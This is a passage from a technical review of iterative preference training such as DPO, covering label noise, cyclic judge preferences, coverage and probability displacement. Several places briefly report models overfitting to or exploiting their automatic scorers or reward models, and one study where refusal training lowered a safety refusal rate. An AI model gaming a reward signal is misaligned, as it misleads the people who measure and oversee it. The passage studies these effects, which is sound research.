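| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |

The fall in the third round at 10% noise is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, because the win rate on prompts from another dataset also fell, from 57.4% to 51.1%. The UltraRM score dropped too, so the policy was not simply learning to raise that score. Exact training would not produce a fall, because flipping 10% of labels does not change the ranking of the outputs.

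Merging adds 6.9 points in the third round even without flipped labels, so it must do more than protect against noise. A merged reference lags behind the current policy, much like the partly fixed reference that Chen and colleagues analyse, and may help mainly by restraining the updates. However, their convergence theorems do not apply to merging, because it averages weights while their reference mixes probabilities.

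### Image generators

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, applied self-judged rounds to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their method, self-amplified iterative learning, shares only its acronym with the SAIL algorithm for language models. It starts with 50,000 human comparisons, about 6% of the public dataset Pick-a-Pic. In each later round, the model generates eight images per prompt and scores each one by how much more probable it is under the current model than under the initial one. The highest- and lowest-scoring images form a training pair, and the method mixes these pairs with the original human comparisons.

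This score contains only what the model has already learned. If choices followed this score under the Bradley–Terry model and each round used the previous model as the reference, an exact round without human data would double the log-ratio between the current and initial models. This would amplify the original human signal and any errors in it.

After three rounds on the smaller version of Stable Diffusion and two on the larger, the models beat a DPO model trained on the whole dataset on three of four outside scorers. The exception was PickScore, whose makers also collected Pick-a-Pic, so it is arguably the scorer closest to the preferences the method is meant to learn.

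Two of their smaller tests show that a training judge's score can diverge from other measures. One test left out the human comparisons. The model's scores for its own images rose above 90%, and images from different random seeds began to look alike. The second round scored slightly lower than the first on one outside scorer and higher on two others, where it was still below the version with human data. In the other test, an aesthetics model replaced the self-judgement for one round. The aesthetics score rose from 5.42 to 5.53, more than under self-judgement, but the score on HPSv2, a model of human preference, fell from 26.38 to 26.35.

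*BideDPO* (2025) trains image generators to follow both a text prompt and a second condition. Its results improved for three rounds and declined slightly in the fourth. The paper suggests that the model had begun to overfit to its automatic scorer. *POET* (2025) trains models that rewrite prompts for image generators. All its measures improved for six rounds. After that, image quality and aesthetics declined, while the match between text and image kept improving. The first six rounds went through the training set once, so the decline may come from reusing data rather than from the number of rounds.

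### When the gains stop

Repeated rounds in other domains follow a similar pattern. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains models to rewrite mathematical proofs, made most of its progress in the first two or three rounds. Results peaked in the second round for reducing dependencies and in the third for length and modularity. The paper attributes the later plateau to the model having already learned the most common improvements. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used up to six rounds of DPO to train a model that describes another network's internal activity in words. Large early gains were followed by small ones. Different inputs still led to different descriptions, but individual descriptions kept getting more repetitive, which a check for variety across outputs would have missed.

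Both papers choose which round to keep by measured performance. Their results don't support a general rule about three rounds, because a "round" can mean 1,000 instructions or 60,000 pairs. In theory, the policy also depends on T/β when the reference moves, so doubling β should make the best round come about twice as late.

The next table sets the main experiments beside the theory that comes closest to each.

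| Study | Rounds | Judge in training | Reference | Separate measure | Nearest theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, restarted runs | 4 | Proxy, refitted to new gold labels | Supervised model | Gold model | On-policy learning with limited data |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2, after supervised training | The model, by prompt | Previous model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Generation–verification gap |
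| Pang and colleagues | 4 | Known answers | Previous model | Accuracy on new problems | Exact DPO, moving reference |
| Shen and colleagues | Varied | PairRM | Previous model | Benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo | Exact DPO, moving reference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | Preference model fitted once | Supervised model | Gold model | Lower bound for a fixed dataset |
| *TPMM-DPO* | 3 | UltraRM with flipped labels | Merged earlier models | GPT-4.1-nano | Partly fixed reference |
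| He and colleagues | 2–3 | The model's implied score | Previous model | Four image scorers | Sharpening, plus human data |

Only the first of these loops gets new labels for general preferences from the true judge in every round, and that judge is itself a model. Pang and colleagues also have true labels, but only because their problems have known answers. The CIFAR-10 loop of Ferbach and colleagues is similarly artificial, since its true labels come from a simulated user.

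### Rounds in developers' pipelines

Commercial developers have used both human and automatic labels. Anthropic's 2022 pipeline used weekly human comparisons, and Wolf and colleagues note that it restarted each policy from the supervised model. The pipeline also pooled comparisons, which makes it close to the design that proved most robust in their simulation. In 2023, the company Snorkel AI used a cheaper method for a Mistral model. Shen and colleagues report that the current model answered prompts from a public dataset, PairRM ranked the answers, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. Such a loop produces new outputs, but the preferences still come from a fixed reward model. Shen and colleagues also cite Meta's Llama 3 as a model for which iterative preference training worked at scale.

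The source of the labels matters more than the number of rounds for a guarantee about people's preferences. A pipeline like Anthropic's can correct a reward model where the new policy exploits it, because people see the outputs that do so. A pipeline with a frozen judge can run for longer at little cost, but the judge's initial errors remain in every later round.

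## Measurements of whether the assumptions hold

An experiment can show that a model improves over several rounds, but a theorem explains the improvement only if its assumptions hold. The main families of proofs make different assumptions. In the table, "any distribution" means the model class contains every possible policy.

| Proofs | Preferences | Realizability | Coverage | Optimisation | Labels | Tastes |
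|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact curation, exact DPO | One score per output | Any distribution | Best outputs possible from the start | Exact | Unlimited, honest | Fixed |
| Curation with changing tastes | One score per output in each round | Any distribution | Enough reference data or a large initial lead | Exact | Unlimited, honest | Follow a known rule |
| On-policy DPO, limited data | Bradley–Terry | Target in the class | First batch of about C comparisons | Exact minimum in each round | New in every round, honest | Fixed |
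| Exploration | Usually Bradley–Terry | Target in the class | Low coverability or few features | Exact minimum or idealised planner | New in every round, honest | Fixed |
| Repeated IPO | General | Any distribution | Reference gives every output some probability | Exact | Exact win rates | Fixed |
| Nash methods | General | Any distribution | Often a Nash policy that uses every output | Exact, or errors that shrink fast | Exact win probabilities | Fixed |
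| Sharpening | The model's own log-probability | Target in the class | About C draws per prompt | Exact minimum | None from people | Not relevant |

### Cyclic choices

Language-model judges are the easiest raters to test for cycles, because a researcher can have them compare as many outputs as needed. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare three models' answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, presenting each pair in both orders. Its choices were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts, only slightly better than chance, since choosing the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

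Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts. This result supports leaderboard rankings more than it supports the theorems' assumptions, which apply to each prompt separately.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested model judges on questions that call for long answers and found cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They appear to count only cases in which the judge prefers A to B and B to C, so random choices would produce a cycle 50% of the time. Newer judges may well be more consistent than all three.

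Comparable rates for people are harder to obtain, since many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt. The 1.6% of cyclic sets in the HelpSteer simulations came from choosing attributes at random. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) provides a rough guide. If everyone has a consistent ranking of three options, and the shares of the six possible rankings are random, the majority preference is cyclic in about 6% of populations. People with similar tastes should produce fewer cycles, but cycles have more opportunities to occur when there are more outputs.

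Researchers disagree about whether the cycles are just noise. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) attributes most of them to noise, because removing cycles from the preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation by having seven open models repeatedly compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, with varied wording and order. If choices come from one score per item plus independent noise, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly all cases, the models violated this rule more than noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

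However, a regular pattern need not reflect values. The violations also appeared in the two factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B treated Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in some answers and as the 41st in others. A cycle in a judge's choices can therefore be a persistent mistake, which an algorithm for cyclic preferences would preserve.

The guarantees that depend on π⋆ do not hold on a prompt with cyclic preferences, but those for IPO and Nash methods still do. If 5% of prompts had cyclic preferences, the score-based guarantees would still hold for the other 95%, provided that the model can learn each prompt independently.

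### How well one score fits

Counting cycles understates how often the Bradley–Terry model fails. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains that preferences can have a cyclic component without containing a visible cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add up along a chain, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 73% of the time, the items still rank in the order A, B, C, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three percentages.

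Xu and colleagues measured this kind of misfit by predicting the judge's preference on each pair in a triple from its preferences on the other two. The average error, which would be zero for a perfect fit, was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Another test is to predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and compared a single Bradley–Terry model with a mixture of up to five, each with its own scores and rate of random answers. The mixture predicted at least as well in most cases. Its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

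They also fitted the mixture to data from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a runaway car should spare. One set of scores, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors sparing doctors and executives over them, and a third has the remaining 15%. A single set of scores would average these views. But the groups are inferred only from the choices, and correlated errors could produce a similar pattern.

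A single score per response can still predict choices well when the true preferences don't follow such a score. In one test, Zhang and colleagues treated a language-model judge's preferences as the true ones and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to preference data. The fitted model predicted 82% of the judge's choices, but its probabilities were off by 24 percentage points on average. Such errors matter for DPO-style training because the score gaps come from the probabilities. If a model predicts 97% where the true figure is 73%, the implied gap is 3.5 instead of 1, which has the same effect as cutting β by more than two thirds.

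When the ranking is clear but no score fits exactly, DPO still has a solution, but it depends on which outputs the annotators compare. The best output may still rank first, but the theorems no longer guarantee how close the policy is to a fixed target.

### Disagreement and labelling errors

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building preference data for reward models, reports that labels made by people had 81% human agreement on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Labels made by language models had 75% and 63%.

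The Bradley–Terry model predicts disagreement between raters whenever two scores are close, so disagreement alone does not contradict it. If each rater picks the better answer 86% of the time, two raters agree 76% of the time. Groups of raters with lasting differences could produce the same rate of agreement, and only repeated choices by the same people could distinguish the two explanations.

Automatic judges often disagree with people. In the study by Jahan and colleagues, three language models matched the human choice on 68% to 69% of pairs, and a logistic regression on nine features, such as coherence and completeness, also reached 68%. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs and chose the longer answer in 248 of them. But about 70% of the human labels came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, so part of the disagreement may reflect how people vote rather than mistakes by the judges.

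The cost depends on whether the errors are random. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, a win probability p becomes

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)·(p − 1/2).

If labels are flipped with probability ε, the better output still wins more often as long as ε is below one half. Detecting a small lead takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is about 6 times as many at 30% flips and 100 times as many at 45%. The bound in *Beyond RLHF* behaves similarly, requiring four times as many comparisons if annotators' choices depend half as sharply on the target's log-probabilities.

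Random errors also add a bias that more data will not remove. When 30% of the choices are flipped, a score gap of 1 looks like 0.37 and a gap of 2 looks like 0.63, so DPO stays too close to the reference model. The gaps do not shrink in proportion, so the resulting choices no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

In Zhang and colleagues' three-round experiment, the average gain in gold reward over the supervised model was 1.71 with clean labels, 0.82 with 30% of labels flipped, and −1.50 with 45% flipped. Slower learning could explain a small gain but not a large loss. The loss fits the earlier explanation that a frozen preference model repeats its errors in every round.

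Systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, need not slow the loop at all, but they change its target.

### Coverage in practice

A practical stand-in for coverage is the chance that a base model gives at least one good answer in k draws. If each draw succeeds with probability q, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A target policy that always answers well must then make some good answer at least 1/q times as likely as the base model does.

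Song and colleagues measured the base model Qwen-2-72B's accuracy as 41% on trivia questions and 9% on small Sudoku puzzles. These accuracies correspond on average to ratios of about 2.4 and 11, which are both harmless.

However, an average success rate can hide prompts that the model never solves. If the model had a 9% chance on every puzzle, ten draws would solve 61% of them and 128 draws would solve nearly all. But extra draws wouldn't help if it always solved the same 9% of puzzles and never the others. Developers therefore need success rates for each prompt, though even these can leave the ratio very uncertain. After 128 failures in a row, they can only be 95% confident that q is below about 2.3%, which is compatible with a ratio of 43 or of a million.

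The proxy can also give too high an estimate, because it counts lucky guesses and badly explained answers as successes. For open-ended requests, someone first has to decide what counts as a good response.

Under the bound in *Beyond RLHF*, poor coverage only slows learning, but the on-policy guarantee of Kim and colleagues no longer holds if coverage is poor and the first batch is too small. Neither guarantee holds if the base model can never produce a good answer, no matter how many samples it generates.

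### Changing tastes

Wei and colleagues cite three kinds of evidence that using a model changes people. Biased writing assistants shift users' opinions on the topic they are writing about, help from language models alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write, and people who work with AI produce more similar work. These findings support the assumption that models influence their users. They do not measure how much users' preferences change in one round, and a user whose opinion has changed may still choose the same answer from a pair.

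The speed at which tastes drift strongly affects short loops. If tastes move 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, five rounds replace about 5% of the original taste, but at 10% per round they replace 41%. Under the co-evolution theorem, the loop still reaches a single end point if it includes enough reference data, but without such data the drift can change which output wins.

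Tastes can also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose each round multiplies the model's distance to the current target by ρ, and the target then moves by at most d. The distance eventually settles at or below d/(1 − ρ), so slow drift adds an error term but does not remove the guarantee.

The guarantees also assume that reference data come from a fixed source, which changes in how people write could violate. If a share h of the supposedly human data imitates the current model, the guaranteed minimum probability of an output falls from (1 − s)·p_ref to (1 − s)(1 − h)·p_ref. With s = 0.5 and h = 0.2, each output is guaranteed at least 40% of its reference probability instead of 50%.

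### When the target is outside the model class

Many proofs for limited data assume linear softmax policies, whose features stay fixed, but a neural network's features change during training. For small enough updates, the network behaves approximately like a linear softmax policy whose features are the gradients of each output's log-probability. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses this approximation to study what happens when the model class cannot represent the true scores.

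They show that DPO then finds the scores within the class that best match the observed win probabilities, weighted by how often annotators compare each pair. In their example, three outputs start with equal probability, and a single parameter θ multiplies the weight of the second-best output by e^θ and that of the best by e^(−θ). If almost all comparisons are between the second-best and the worst output, DPO raises the probability of the second-best and thereby lowers that of the best. This happens even with unlimited, error-free Bradley–Terry data.

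With β = 1 and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exact solutions are as follows.

| Policy | Best output | Second-best | Worst | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost only second-best against worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, limit of on-policy rounds with a fixed reference | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 1.36 |
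| Best policy in the class on the penalised objective | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| π⋆, outside the class | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 |

Repeated rounds help here when the current model supplies the pairs, because comparisons then concentrate on the outputs it produces and the fit becomes more accurate for those outputs. The proofs for unlimited data do not capture this benefit. Even after training on the lopsided dataset, one on-policy round would return the policy to almost even probabilities, and later rounds would approach the limit in the table. Gopalan and colleagues propose a different remedy, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to account for what the policy cannot represent. It outperformed DPO in their language-model tests.

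*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) explains why, when realizability fails, the added error term may be much larger than the distance from π⋆ to the nearest policy in the class. Preference training selects the policy that best fits the preference data, and that policy can be far from the one closest to π⋆. A proof needs a further condition to rule this out, roughly that the fit worsens in proportion to the distance from π⋆.

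### When DPO lowers both outputs

DPO often makes both outputs in a pair less probable. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, on 100 pairs of responses. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected ones fell from −259 to −437. The loss still improved because it depends only on the gap between the two, which grew from 12 to 129.

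Exact training can do this too. In the running three-output example with β = 0.5, the middle output's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.27 under the target and the worst output's falls from 0.60 to 0.07, with the lost probability going to the best output. The effect is harmful only when the probability goes to a worse output.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that preference training sometimes makes the preferred response less likely. They trained three models on single prompts with one-word answers, and the probability of the preferred word fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at its lowest point. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

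A linear softmax model with one feature can reproduce this. Let the feature be 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes", with starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Lowering the feature's weight by 1 raises the odds of "No" against "Never" from 8.5 to about 23, as the annotator wants, but it also lowers the probability of "No" to 0.45 and raises that of "Yes" to 0.53. The model cannot increase the odds of "No" against "Never" without also making "Yes" more likely, even though no comparison included "Yes".

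Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the fall. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to another cause, spillover between related responses. One training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other, but training on many similar responses at once did not always do so.

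Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and found that further passes over the same preference pairs made the model worse. Its win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one pass to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass.

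They argue that this happens because the DPO loss does not determine what happens to outputs outside the dataset. They prove that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes in probability only for outputs in the dataset. If some output outside the dataset scores at least as high as those in it, the optimum of that objective gives every output in the dataset at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, strengthens the penalty on an output as its probability falls. Its win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it prevented the decline but hardly improved the summaries.

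Another remedy is to add an ordinary supervised loss term on the preferred responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term, and the implied score of preferred responses stayed within 0.08 of zero while that of rejected ones fell to −14.2. This is only indirect evidence that the term helps, because the paper included no training run without it. Razin and colleagues found filtering more effective.

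Fresh comparisons should also help, because a model that has started to answer "Yes" will produce that answer in the next round, where annotators can reject it. Until then, users may see the bad answers.

How inexact optimisation affects a guarantee depends on the proof. A constant error per step adds an error term to the analyses of momentum and of Li and colleagues' constrained method, but it removes COMAL's guarantee. For DPO, a small training loss doesn't mean this error is small, because the loss can keep falling while probability moves to outputs that nobody has compared.
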